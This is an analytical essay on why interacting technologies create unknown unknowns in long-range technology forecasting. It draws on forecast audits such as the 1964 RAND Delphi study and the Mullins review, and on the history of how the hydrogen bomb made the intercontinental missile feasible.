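# Unknown unknowns in long-range technology forecasting: how interacting technologies upset predictions

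## What an unknown unknown is, and why interactions matter

Long-range technology forecasting means predicting, ten or more years ahead, what technologies people will have and how they will use them. Most of these forecasts cover one technology at a time, predicting, for example, the price of solar panels or the range of a missile. An unknown unknown is an outcome that the forecaster has not thought of and so has given no probability. A known unknown is an outcome the forecaster has thought of but whose probability or timing is uncertain. One common argument against trusting long-range forecasts is that technologies change one another, that no forecaster has thought of some of the results, and that these omissions cause larger errors the further ahead a forecast reaches.

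Technologies interact when a change in one alters what another can do, what it costs or how people use it. The internet is a simple example. Engineers designed the early network to connect timesharing mainframes, large computers that many users shared. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that ordinary people could get onto it only after personal computers, and later smartphones and wireless data networks, had spread. A forecast of the network alone would have pointed to more mainframes sharing more work, and a forecast of small computers alone to cheaper machines on more desks, but neither would have included social media. The example only illustrates the mechanism, since someone who thought about networks and small computers together could have foreseen much of the outcome.

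### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report from the US National Academies, separates three states a forecaster can be in. Its committee adapted the terms from a 1992 article by Faber and colleagues:

- Risk: the forecaster thinks the probabilities of the outcomes are known.
- Uncertainty: the forecaster knows or has predicted the outcomes, but not their probabilities.
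- Ignorance: the forecaster does not know the outcomes.

A bet on a fair die is an example of risk, and the year in which a fusion plant first sells electricity is an example of uncertainty. Nobody can give an example of their own present ignorance, because any outcome they can name is one they have already thought of.

The committee further divides ignorance into closed and open. In closed ignorance, people cannot or will not accept that some outcomes are unknown to them. In open ignorance they accept it, but can still go wrong because one person lacks information that others have, a group shares the same blind spots, a shock arrives from outside, or forecasters lack the tools to analyse the information they have. The committee calls this last problem complexity ignorance. It matters most for interactions because it leaves dependencies and feedback loops hidden. Asking a wider range of people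 helps with personal and group ignorance. The committee is much less hopeful about complexity, since the tools to model every agent in an economy or a society do not exist and may never exist. It recommends a modest remedy, which is to track several large systems for early signs of change.

### Three kinds of surprise

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in 2002, though engineers already knew the phrase in the 1950s. People now use it for almost anything unexpected, which is too loose to test. *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) sorts surprises by what the surprised person believed beforehand and explains the differences with roulette. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00 and a European wheel does not. Suppose the wheel is American and the ball lands on 00.

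Suppose three roulette players lose their money when the ball lands on 00. The first had only seen European wheels, which have no 00, so she never imagined that outcome. The second knew both kinds of wheel but dismissed 00 because he thought this one was European. The third knew the wheel was American but misjudged 00 as less likely than it was. Only the unimagined outcome is strictly an unknown unknown.

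Technology supplies cases of each:

- Unimagined. Chemists patented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants by 1930, and scientists had established by 1934 that the ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, notes that nobody identified the link between the two until 1974, some forty years into widespread use. Here a technology met the atmosphere rather than another technology, but the structure is the same: two familiar things and a connection that no one had drawn.
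- Dismissed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025. US policymakers had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI, as Langan Riekhof and Lin recount.
- Misjudged. US intelligence expected a Soviet atomic bomb. It came in August 1949, at least five years before the estimates had put it.

DeepSeek's R1 did not shock most AI researchers, because they had been reading the Chinese papers. The same event can surprise some people and not others, so "nobody conceived of it" is a much stronger claim than "the planners did not conceive of it". Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, puts events that others know about but we do not in a separate category, and argues that they need different measures from true unknown unknowns. Tyson Browning, who writes about project management on the research blog i2Insights,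 goes further, arguing that many and perhaps most of the unknown unknowns that derail projects were knowable in advance, and that investigators commonly find after a disaster that somebody on the project did know. He also acknowledges that some come from unforeseen interactions among familiar parts.

Faulkner and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a question that a person does not know to ask. By their definition, the player who has never heard of 00 has a known unknown, because the player knows to ask where the ball will land but has not imagined one of the answers. The distinction makes no difference to a forecast, since the outcome is given no probability in either case. But it is a useful warning that a forecaster can ask the right question and still leave out the right answer.

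### The Hoover framework

Langan Riekhof and Lin wrote their paper for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They then sort such surprises into six categories, roughly by where in a technology's life the surprise occurs:

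1. Revolutionary science, such as penicillin, or cold fusion if it had worked.
2. Timing, as with the Soviet bomb.
3. Unintended and novel applications, for instance hobby drones carrying grenades.
4. Unexpected diffusion and adoption. Facebook began as a site for college students and within a decade was a news source in many countries.
5. Long-term secondary implications: the printing press overturned power structures, and asbestos turned out to cause cancer.
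6. Compounding and cascading effects, where the outcome depends on other technologies or on changes in society. The internet is their example.

They call surprises in this last category the most challenging to forecast. This is a plausible judgement by two experienced analysts, but they don't count how many forecasts were right or wrong in each category. They describe the framework as provisional and accept that real cases may span several categories. Drones are a likely example, since a novel application may depend on cheap cameras and radios.

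An outcome in any of the six categories may have been unimagined, dismissed or misjudged. A cascading effect, for example, was misjudged if someone predicted the combination in detail but got the decade wrong. The interaction was then hard to time, but it was never an unknown unknown.

### Trend extrapolation, base rates and calibration

Testing the argument requires three ideas from forecasting. Trend extrapolation means predicting that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will happen.

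Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used all three, or close variants of them, on the unit costs of 53 technologies. For each past year in the record, they took the average rate of change over the previous five years, extended it by up to 20 years, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Because most cost records are short, they pooled the errors from all the technologies to get a base rate for how wrong such forecasts usually are. From the pooled errors they could estimate, for example, that solar modules had roughly a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

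They checked calibration by comparing the predicted spread of errors with the actual spread. A simple model in which each year's shock is independent of the last predicted squared errors about half the actual size. When they let shocks carry over partly from one year to the next, predictions and results agreed well across the 20 years. Some of that agreement comes from choosing the strength of the carry-over to fit those same errors, although a single value might not have worked at every horizon.

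Each tool handles unknown unknowns poorly. A trend needs a quantity that somebody already measures. A base rate needs comparable cases, and people may disagree about which cases are comparable to a new combination of technologies. Calibration covers only the outcomes that received a probability, so a forecaster can have an excellent score on a hundred questions and still miss the largest event of the period because none of the questions covered it.

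### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument from interactions runs like this:

1. Large outcomes depend on several technologies changing together.
2. The effects of these technologies on one another are not additive: the joint effect differs from the sum of what each would do alone.
3. Forecasters mostly treat technologies singly.
4. Some of the combinations that matter are on nobody's list.
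5. Therefore the errors of forecasts grow with the horizon.

All four premises are at least partly empirical, and they are not equally secure.

There is broad historical support for the premise that large outcomes depend on several technologies. In *Can examining cross-disciplinary interactions illuminate unknown unknowns?*, Szostak charted dozens of major transformations, including the rise of agriculture and the growth of state bureaucracies, and found that every one involved interactions between things that different academic disciplines study. But these interactions involve population, politics and climate as well as technology, and anyone who looks for several causes of a big event will find them. The premise would be weakened if many of the large outcomes on a list compiled by a neutral rule traced back to a single technology. Asbestos would be one example, since it needed no second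 invention to cause cancer. It is therefore safer to claim only that many large outcomes depend on several technologies.

The claim that effects are not additive has better numbers behind it, and in the model they come from, links between fields can slow a field's growth as well as speed it up. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) covers the 9.83 million patents that the United States granted between 1836 and 2017, in about 650 fields, and uses citations to measure how much each field draws on the others. In its model, a field's output of new knowledge is its research effort multiplied by the knowledge stocks of the fields it relies on, with each term raised to a power. Suppose two fields each draw half their knowledge from the other, and research effort grows 2% a year in one and 5% in the other. With the paper's illustrative parameters,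 their knowledge grows in the long run at 2.75% and 4.25% a year, whereas without the link it would grow at 2% and 5%. If the growth of effort in the slower field doubles to 4%, the same equations give 4.75% for the other field, even though its own research effort still grows at 5%.

A forecaster who watched both fields would do better than one who watched only that second field, and Pichler and colleagues found this in the patent data. Adding the links between fields improved predictability by 20% on average over models that treat each field alone, even with no knowledge of the future, and by 28% when the model also had the neighbouring fields' future growth rates. Interactions are therefore real, and some of them are regular enough to forecast. Patent counts cannot show what people will do with the inventions, though, and much also remains uncertain within this literature. *A new mapping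 of technological interdependence* (2023) lists, as one open question, how a shock in one sector spreads to the innovation performance of another.

A survey of published forecasts could settle whether forecasters mostly treat technologies in isolation. Szostak gives a reason to expect that they do, which is that scholars study interactions within their own discipline and usually ignore the rest. Among the exceptions are the integrated assessment models Andrews describes, which climate policy analysts use to join the details of individual energy technologies to a model of the whole economy. Because these models include so much, any single prediction from them is extremely uncertain, and he thinks they serve best for exploring "what if" questions. Treating a technology in isolation is not always a mistake, since Farmer and Lafond got usable forecasts of cost that way.

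The premise about missing combinations is partly arithmetic, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of technologies and no list can hold them all. But most combinations come to nothing, so the premise also needs evidence that important ones were missing. A single written forecast found in an archive is enough to refute any particular case. Hindsight makes cases harder to judge, because a vague old remark can look like a prediction after the event, and a real prediction that nobody heeded is easily lost. One solid case is enough to establish that "some" combinations were on no list, but it is more useful to know how often this happens, which can't be determined from a few striking stories.

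The conclusion does not quite follow as it stands. It needs the further assumption that interactions pile up with time, so that a 20-year forecast is exposed to more of them than a 2-year one. That is reasonable. The trouble is that errors grow with the horizon anyway. In Farmer and Lafond's model every technology is on its own, with no interactions represented at all, and the average squared error still rises roughly in proportion to

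$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, the second from having estimated the slope slightly wrong. With $m = 5$, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year (the errors are in the logarithm of cost).

So growing errors alone are not evidence for the argument. Evidence would be errors that grow faster than this, or larger errors for technologies that depend heavily on others. Farmer and Lafond found no strong support for a different rate of growth. Trends in their data sometimes broke, but the breaks were "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead showed signs of bias, with progress somewhat slower than predicted, but there was much less data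 at those horizons.

This is the best evidence against the argument, but it has two limits. First, Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. Second, they forecast only unit cost. Unit cost keeps its meaning for decades, whatever people do with the product, and if an interaction makes the product cheaper, the cost trend already includes that effect. There is no comparable data series for forecasting a technology's uses. A forecaster in the mainframe era could have got the future price of computing about right and still not listed social media among its uses.

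## The 1964 RAND study and later audits of long-range forecasts

Farmer and Lafond had yearly records of costs. Other kinds of long-range forecast lack such records, so researchers test them by going back to old documents and counting how many predictions came true. These audits are the closest thing to a track record for long-range forecasting.

In one of the documents they score, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) are unusually open about where their forecasts came from. They asked panels of experts what would happen over the next 50 years. They ran the study at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that began as a research arm of the US Air Force.

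### The Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers after each round, and can then revise their own. The method is meant to pool opinions without a meeting, where a persuasive speaker can win support for a weak argument and people dislike abandoning a view they have stated in public. RAND dates the method to its own work in the late 1940s, and hundreds of Delphi studies followed around the world.

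The 1964 study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart, with some 14 or 15 replies a round. For the science panel, the rounds went like this:

1. An open question asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The replies produced 49 items.
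2. For each item, every expert spread probabilities over a series of future periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance, then took the median of those years and the range covering the middle half of the panel.
3. They judged that ten items had a reasonable consensus and invited objections. They sent 17 of the others back, some of them reworded, and asked experts with unusual dates to explain themselves.
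4. They repeated the exercise, this time showing the panel both the majority view and the minority's reasons.

Some dates moved a long way between rounds. The median date for the use of personality-control drugs was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, a shift of 67 years in about four months. The panel's range also narrowed. But Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed. They guessed that the clearer wording had narrowed the range, and were even less sure why the median had moved. The method reliably shows how far a group agrees, but it doesn't establish whether the group is right.

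### Hits, misses and statements nobody can check

Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers into short sketches of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. Some of the forecasts were good. The space panel's median date for a global system of communication satellites was 1968, and one was working by 1969. Others were far off. The panels expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, controlled fusion power by about 1986 and people on Mars by 2000. They put the world's population in 2000 at 5.1 billion, about a billion too low. The population panel had deliberately set its forecast well below an extrapolation of past growth, so in this case expert judgement moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

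One wrong forecast involved interacting technologies. The automation panel foresaw newspapers and magazines reaching homes electronically, but as facsimiles printed by a machine in the house, and the study lists this as a feature of 2100, not 2000. By 2000 many people were already reading newspapers on a screen, through home computers and the internet, with no need for the special printer. The panel got the date and the form wrong because it had a different machine in mind, but it had thought of the use, so this was not an unknown unknown.

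Many of the statements are too vague to score. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cites the forecast of a central data storage facility with "wide access", expected between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. The panels also expected "reliable" weather forecasts without saying how accurate they had to be, and "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses, which could mean one universal vaccine or many ordinary ones. It is also unclear whether antidepressants would count as the personality drugs they forecast.

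### The Mullins audit

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the largest audit of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned it from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology and chose the documents. The forecasts came from sixteen of these documents, including the RAND study, *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA reports, several United Nations projections and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and found 761 specific enough to assess. It could check the outcomes of 435 of those, or 57%, and left out the rest for lack of time or good evidence.

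The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 had an interval of ten years, so the event had to occur between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave its own range of dates, the team used that range instead. A forecast failed if the event came too early, too late or never.

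By these rules, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology, 31% for energy and 18% for the economy. Forecasts that continued a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer or mathematical models 38%, those from scenarios 30% and those from expert opinion 16%.

The RAND study supplied nearly all the forecasts in the expert opinion group, so the figure for that group doesn't show whether experts forecast badly in general or only these panels did, on these subjects. The counts in Mullins's tables are also inconsistent. One table lists 11 successes in 61 forecasts for the RAND study but gives the rate as 16.4%, which is 10 in 61. Another lists 10 in 61 for expert opinion, and an appendix lists 9. The RAND study did poorly by any of these counts.

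The 1964 RAND study may have done somewhat less poorly than its score suggests. Its sketch of 1984 includes "light-weight rocket-type personnel armament", and Mullins's team counted this as a 42-year error because the US Army had the bazooka in 1942. The team correctly suspected that the experts had meant something else. The weapons panel's full description was of cheap, silent plastic projectiles lit with a match. A forecast of small tactical nuclear weapons failed for a similar reason, since the Army had fielded one by 1961.

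The dates in Mullins's database are also a problem. It records a RAND forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use "between 1972 and 1988", but in the original study those years mark the middle half of the experts' estimates of when the probability would reach 50%. An expert who answered 1975 thought there was an even chance that it would take longer. If a forecast counts as correct only when the event falls within the range, a panel that agreed closely has a narrower range than one that disagreed widely, and even perfectly calibrated experts could score badly.

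Mullins's conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess is not supported for expert opinion. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time after the team removed a few extreme errors, while the audit estimated that a guess would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test could show only that a method was significantly worse than guessing. It did not show this for expert opinion, but that doesn't mean expert opinion was better than guessing.

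### Whether longer forecasts did worse

If interactions between technologies upset forecasts, errors should be larger at longer horizons. Mullins's results are consistent with this, although the success rate barely changed with the horizon (34% at 10 years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20). Mullins allowed larger errors at longer horizons, so a 10-year forecast could miss by 3 years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could miss by 9. Under this rule, the success rate would stay flat if the typical error grew in direct proportion to the horizon.

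An appendix to the audit makes it possible to see how much the wider window helps. It assumes that an event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. The chance that a random guess succeeds for a forecast $t$ years ahead is then

$$p(t) = \frac{1 + 0.6\,t}{59}$$

where the numerator is the width of the window in years. For 10 years ahead this gives 7/59, or 12%. For 30 years it gives 19/59, or 32%.

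| Horizon | Successes | Success rate | Chance for a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

At 10 years the forecasters did almost three times as well as guessing. Beyond 20 years their advantage was much smaller, and they may have had none at the longest horizons. The overall figure of 21% averages over horizons from 1 to 36 years, although the audit contains no forecast shorter than 10 years. Averaging from 10 to 36 gives 25%. These numbers are rough because the 59-year span is arbitrary and the formula doesn't fit forecasts that gave their own ranges, and Muehlhauser finds the baseline unconvincing. But a wider window makes success easier for any span, so the flat success rate is not evidence that forecasts stay as accurate at longer horizons.

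Mullins also measured errors in years and again found no trend with the horizon. However, this check leaves out the predictions that failed most completely. An error in years can be calculated only if the event eventually happened, as it did for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. The team had also removed twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years.

An earlier study by the same group (Fye et al., 2013) did find a decline. Among about 300 technology forecasts, those for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than short- and medium-term ones. The two results are compatible because the 2018 audit included no short-term forecasts. Together they suggest that accuracy falls over the first ten years and probably keeps falling, at a rate nobody has measured well. The cause is not clear from either result. In Farmer and Lafond's model, errors grow with the horizon even if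 technologies never affect one another.

### Why the scores of different audits cannot be compared

Other audits report much higher scores. Muehlhauser (2017) describes one that Richard Albright published in 2002. It covered 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast for the year 2000 in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight experts rated each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", and about 45% passed. The best-rated items included pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright found about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts right, and fewer than half in every other field.

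Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) looked at forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. Their expert appraisers gave the forecasts an average accuracy score of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

*The Year 2000* scored 45% in Albright's audit and 12 successes out of 32 in Mullins's, because the two audits scored different statements by different rules. Since audits can differ in this way, their scores don't show that military forecasters are twice as good as the ones Mullins studied. Muehlhauser raises several objections to reading much into such scores, and three matter most here.

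When a forecast is vague, whether it came true depends on who judges it. Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many of Kahn and Wiener's 100 predictions they thought had happened. One prediction was "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new exercise routine would satisfy. In Mullins's audit, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

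Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the claims that their listed innovations were very likely by 2000. They also listed "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds between 5 to 1 for and 5 to 1 against. From these odds, Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a probability above 83%. Only 45% of the main list proved correct, so they were badly overconfident. Gordon and Helmer did collect probabilities, but in their sketches of 1984 and 2000 they mostly replaced them with plain statements that something "will" happen.

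The third objection is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting things that everybody expects. We can't tell whether business use of computers was a bold forecast in 1967, because there is no poll from that year of other informed people on the same question. Albright's 80% for computing could reflect insight about the field or a list with many safe items.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins audit, although he thinks its collection of forecasts could be useful to someone with a better scoring method. His caution seems right for the audit's comparisons between methods and fields. Its examples of how particular forecasts went wrong are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the original documents.

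The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed a study that avoids most of these problems. He asked experts to assign probabilities to a complete set of answers to each precise question, such as whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract by a given date. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on that question, which provides a baseline. The forecasts looked 1 to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published the main results in 2005, few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. He has said that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, though when Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. This is evidence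 that some things stay partly predictable over decades, but the questions concerned slow-moving politics, and new technology may behave differently. Recent forecasting tournaments on AI apply the same approach to technology, mostly over shorter periods.

### Interactions in the audits

Forecasts about computing and communications did best in Albright's audit, although these fields depend on many technologies at once, including chips, software, networks and satellites. If interactions between technologies were what ruined long-range forecasts, these fields should have done worst. A likely reason they did well is that the successful forecasts were broad. "Pervasive business use of computers" could come true through mainframes, desktop machines or phones, so an unexpected combination of technologies was more likely to help the forecast than to make it fail. The forecast of facsimile newspapers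 was more vulnerable because it named a particular machine.

Mullins's result for the economy, where nearly everything affects everything else, seems to support the argument better. With an 18% success rate, it was the only field that did clearly worse than the others. But many economic forecasts named an exact growth rate or national income, and more than half came from scenarios, a method that also did poorly in other fields. Forecasts from models offer another rough test, because some models, such as the one behind *The Limits to Growth*, link population, food, industry and resources. If leaving out interactions were the main source of error, forecasts from such models should beat those from simple trends. They succeeded less often (38% against 48%), although the difference was not statistically significant and the two methods covered different subjects.

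Mullins's scoring rules also hide interactions between technologies. The team excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", which it considered unverifiable, and split a forecast of two things into two forecasts. These rules are sensible for getting clear verdicts, but they give no credit to a forecaster who saw how two technologies would change each other.

Gordon and Helmer considered some interactions, but only after the panels had answered. They listed military uses for civilian developments that other panels had predicted, such as satellites for commanding troops and weather control for flooding enemy territory. They also compared the population forecast with the food forecasts, and wondered whether the population panel would have stayed so optimistic if it had spent another round or two on its reasons.

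### Outcomes that nobody forecast

An audit calculates the share of listed predictions that came true. The argument about unknown unknowns concerns how many of the important things that happened had been predicted by anyone. An audit can't measure this because, like a calibration score, it leaves out events that no prediction covered. Tetlock's complete sets of answers have the same limit, since they cover every possible answer to the questions he asked, but nobody can score the ones he did not think to ask.

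Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They tried to get around this by first asking the science panel what the world would need, instead of what current trends would produce. The answers included ideas that were new to them, including a direct link between the human brain and a computer. A panel can therefore fill gaps in one person's list, but nobody can tell from the answers what the whole panel has missed.

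The automation panel's final list of 25 developments, for example, includes household robots and automated libraries but no personal computer. Someone on the panel may still have thought of one, since the study dropped many suggestions. The weapons panel proposed 58 systems, and 26 were dropped because most members judged them infeasible or ineffective. Only the original questionnaires could show whether an outcome missing from a published list was dismissed or never imagined.

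To find out whether anyone foresaw a development that turned out to matter, a researcher has to start with the development and search earlier documents for it. This takes much longer than scoring a list of forecasts, and it favours famous surprises.

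## The intercontinental missile and the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1954

The intercontinental ballistic missile is a good case for this kind of search because American officials argued about it in writing for nine years before they decided to build one. Its rocket engines burn for only the first few minutes, and it then coasts above the atmosphere and falls on a target thousands of miles away. On 3 December 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war, spoke to a Senate committee about a 3,000-mile rocket that could carry an atomic bomb and land precisely on a city. He felt confident that "it will not be done for a very long period of time to come", and he wished the public would stop thinking about it (reprinted in Time's *Defense*, 1964).

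The US Air Force put its first Atlas missiles on alert on 31 October 1959, just under 14 years later. Like many forecasts in the audits, Bush's is hard to score, because "a very long period" could mean more or less than 14 years, but his reasons are easier to check.

### Why the forecast was reasonable

The best long-range rocket of 1945 was the German V-2, which carried about a ton of explosive 200 miles. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) traces Bush's argument through his testimony and a 1949 book. Bush thought the V-2 was already close to the limit for a single-stage rocket burning chemical fuel. To go further, engineers would have to shrink the payload, build a far larger rocket or stack several stages, and he thought the cost would be astronomical. Gainor notes that Bush ignored the possibility of better fuels. Bush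 also doubted that a rocket could land close to a distant target. Atomic bombs were scarce and expensive, so he saw no sense in trusting one to "a highly complex and possibly erratic carrier of inherently low precision".

Air Force engineers also worried that a warhead falling back from space would get so hot that no material they knew of could protect it.

Other well-informed people agreed with Bush about the difficulty. In September 1950 Pat Hyland, an industry manager on the military's Guided Missiles Committee, wrote that no missile with a range over 500 miles was likely to have adequate guidance for many years. Air Force headquarters had estimated in 1947 that a long-range missile would take at least ten years to develop. Stever (2002), an engineer who advised the Air Force, calls that "not a bad estimate" in his memoir, *In War and Peace*.

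The Air Force cancelled its only ballistic missile project in 1947 to save money. It returned to the idea in January 1951, after the Korean War had loosened military budgets. According to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, a history of the missile, the new weapon had to carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,750 miles (5,500 according to Gainor), and half of all shots had to land within 1,500 feet of the target. An error of 1,500 feet over that distance is about one part in 20,000. The aircraft company Convair responded with a design 160 feet tall, with five or seven large engines.

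Both demanding requirements depended on the bomb. The missile had to carry a heavy warhead because atomic bombs were heavy, and it had to be accurate because their blast radius was limited.

### What the hydrogen bomb changed

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to make hydrogen atoms fuse, which releases far more energy. President Truman ordered work on one in January 1950, but the designs then available were inadequate. The physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked in 1951. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT (10.4 megatons), more than 800 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The device weighed 82 tons, partly because its liquid fuel needed refrigeration, so no missile could have carried it.

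In March 1953 Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told the Air Force's scientific advisers that by 1960 a one-megaton bomb could weigh less than a ton. Bernard Schriever, an Air Force officer at the meeting, saw what this meant for missiles and went to Princeton to check the forecast with von Neumann. That autumn the Air Force appointed von Neumann to lead a review, code-named Teapot, of its long-range missiles.

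The Teapot committee reported on 10 February 1954, two days after a RAND study by the physicist Bruno Augenstein. Both concluded that the warhead need weigh only 1,500 pounds. The committee thought the Air Force could relax the accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to "at least two, and probably three, nautical miles". By Gainor's account, Augenstein relaxed it only to 3,000 feet. He saw no technical obstacle to success and correctly thought a working missile was possible before 1960. The committee's estimate of six to eight years, which was conditional on the Air Force reorganising the programme, proved slightly pessimistic.

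Hyland was a member of the Teapot committee. Less than four years after dismissing long-range guidance, he helped recommend a missile with ten times the range he had thought practical. The committee also relied on a forecast, since the first test of a lighter hydrogen bomb came three weeks after its report. The Air Force committed to Atlas later that March and gave it top priority in May.

| Plan | Warhead | Half of shots within | Whole missile | Missile per pound of warhead |
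|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 8,000 lb | 1,500 ft | about 1,000,000 lb | 125 lb |
| 1953 | 3,000 lb | 1,500 ft | 440,000 lb | 147 lb |
| 1954 | 1,500 lb | 2–3 nautical miles | 240,000 lb | 160 lb |

The million-pound figure is Schriever's later estimate, reported by Gainor, and the other missile weights come from the Warren Museum. The missile shrank because the warhead got lighter. Better rocketry would have reduced the missile weight needed per pound of warhead, but the last column shows no such reduction, although the ratios are rough because the plans differed in range.

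Guidance improved in these years, and the Warren Museum history cites "major strides" in both guidance and engines. But Gainor finds no breakthrough in guidance comparable to the one in bombs. The Atlas missiles that went on alert in 1959 still steered by radio corrections from the ground.

### The cube-root calculation

A blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield:

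$$R_2 = R_1 \left(\frac{Y_2}{Y_1}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $R$ is the damage radius and $Y$ the yield, before and after the change. A bomb a thousand times as powerful has ten times the damage radius, so if a miss of 1,500 feet was acceptable with the old bomb, a miss of 15,000 feet is acceptable with the new one. That is about 2.5 nautical miles, in the middle of the range the Teapot committee accepted.

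The match is partly a coincidence, because the warhead planned for Atlas was much less than a thousand times as powerful as the one it replaced. Gainor puts one megaton at about 50 times the yield of the atomic warhead first planned for the missile. The cube root of 50 is 3.7, so 1,500 feet becomes about 5,500 feet, or 0.9 nautical miles. To reach two nautical miles through yield alone, the new bomb would have needed about 530 times the power of the old one. Three nautical miles would have required about 1,800 times the power.

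The committee must therefore also have given up some of the large margin in the 1951 requirement. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed most buildings within about a mile, so a similar bomb landing 1,500 feet off target would still have destroyed its target. By the same cube-root rule, a one-megaton bomb does comparable damage out to about four miles, or 3.6 nautical miles, so one that missed by three nautical miles would still barely destroy its target. Augenstein's 3,000 feet was stricter than the calculation required.

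The hydrogen bomb helped much less with the heat of re-entry. In tests, slim, pointed warheads absorbed the heat and melted, though engineers had expected them to cut through the air and stay cooler. In 1952 Julian Allen, an aeronautical engineer at a government laboratory in California, proposed a blunt nose, which pushes a shock wave ahead of it that carries most of the heat into the surrounding air. A lighter warhead made the re-entry problem easier, but Allen's idea came from aerodynamics and did not depend on the bomb. Gainor thinks historians have given the idea too little credit, although he finds much weaker evidence that it influenced the decision to build Atlas.

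### A misjudged missile

Of the three kinds of surprise, the nuclear missile was a misjudged possibility, not an unknown unknown. Two days after Hiroshima, a *New York Times* writer was already speculating about joining atomic explosives to rockets, and physicists had discussed a hydrogen bomb since the war. Bush had the missile on his list but assessed it with the atomic bomb of 1945 in mind. By 1949 he had come close to saying so himself, writing that his objection held "as long as atomic bombs are scarce", but he did not ask what would follow if bombs became plentiful, light or much more powerful.

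The Air Force made a similar mistake with less excuse. It still planned for a heavy atomic warhead when it set its 1951 requirement, a year after Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. But nobody yet had a working hydrogen bomb design, so a planner who assumed a light one would have been guessing.

In November 1945, weeks before Bush testified, the Guided Missiles Committee argued that missiles would have to develop along with atomic warheads. Its proposed national programme, sent to a joint military committee that Bush chaired, recommended missiles with ranges of up to thousands of miles, guided with "precision appropriate to the lethal range of various warheads". Eight years later, the Teapot committee made the same trade-off between accuracy and blast.

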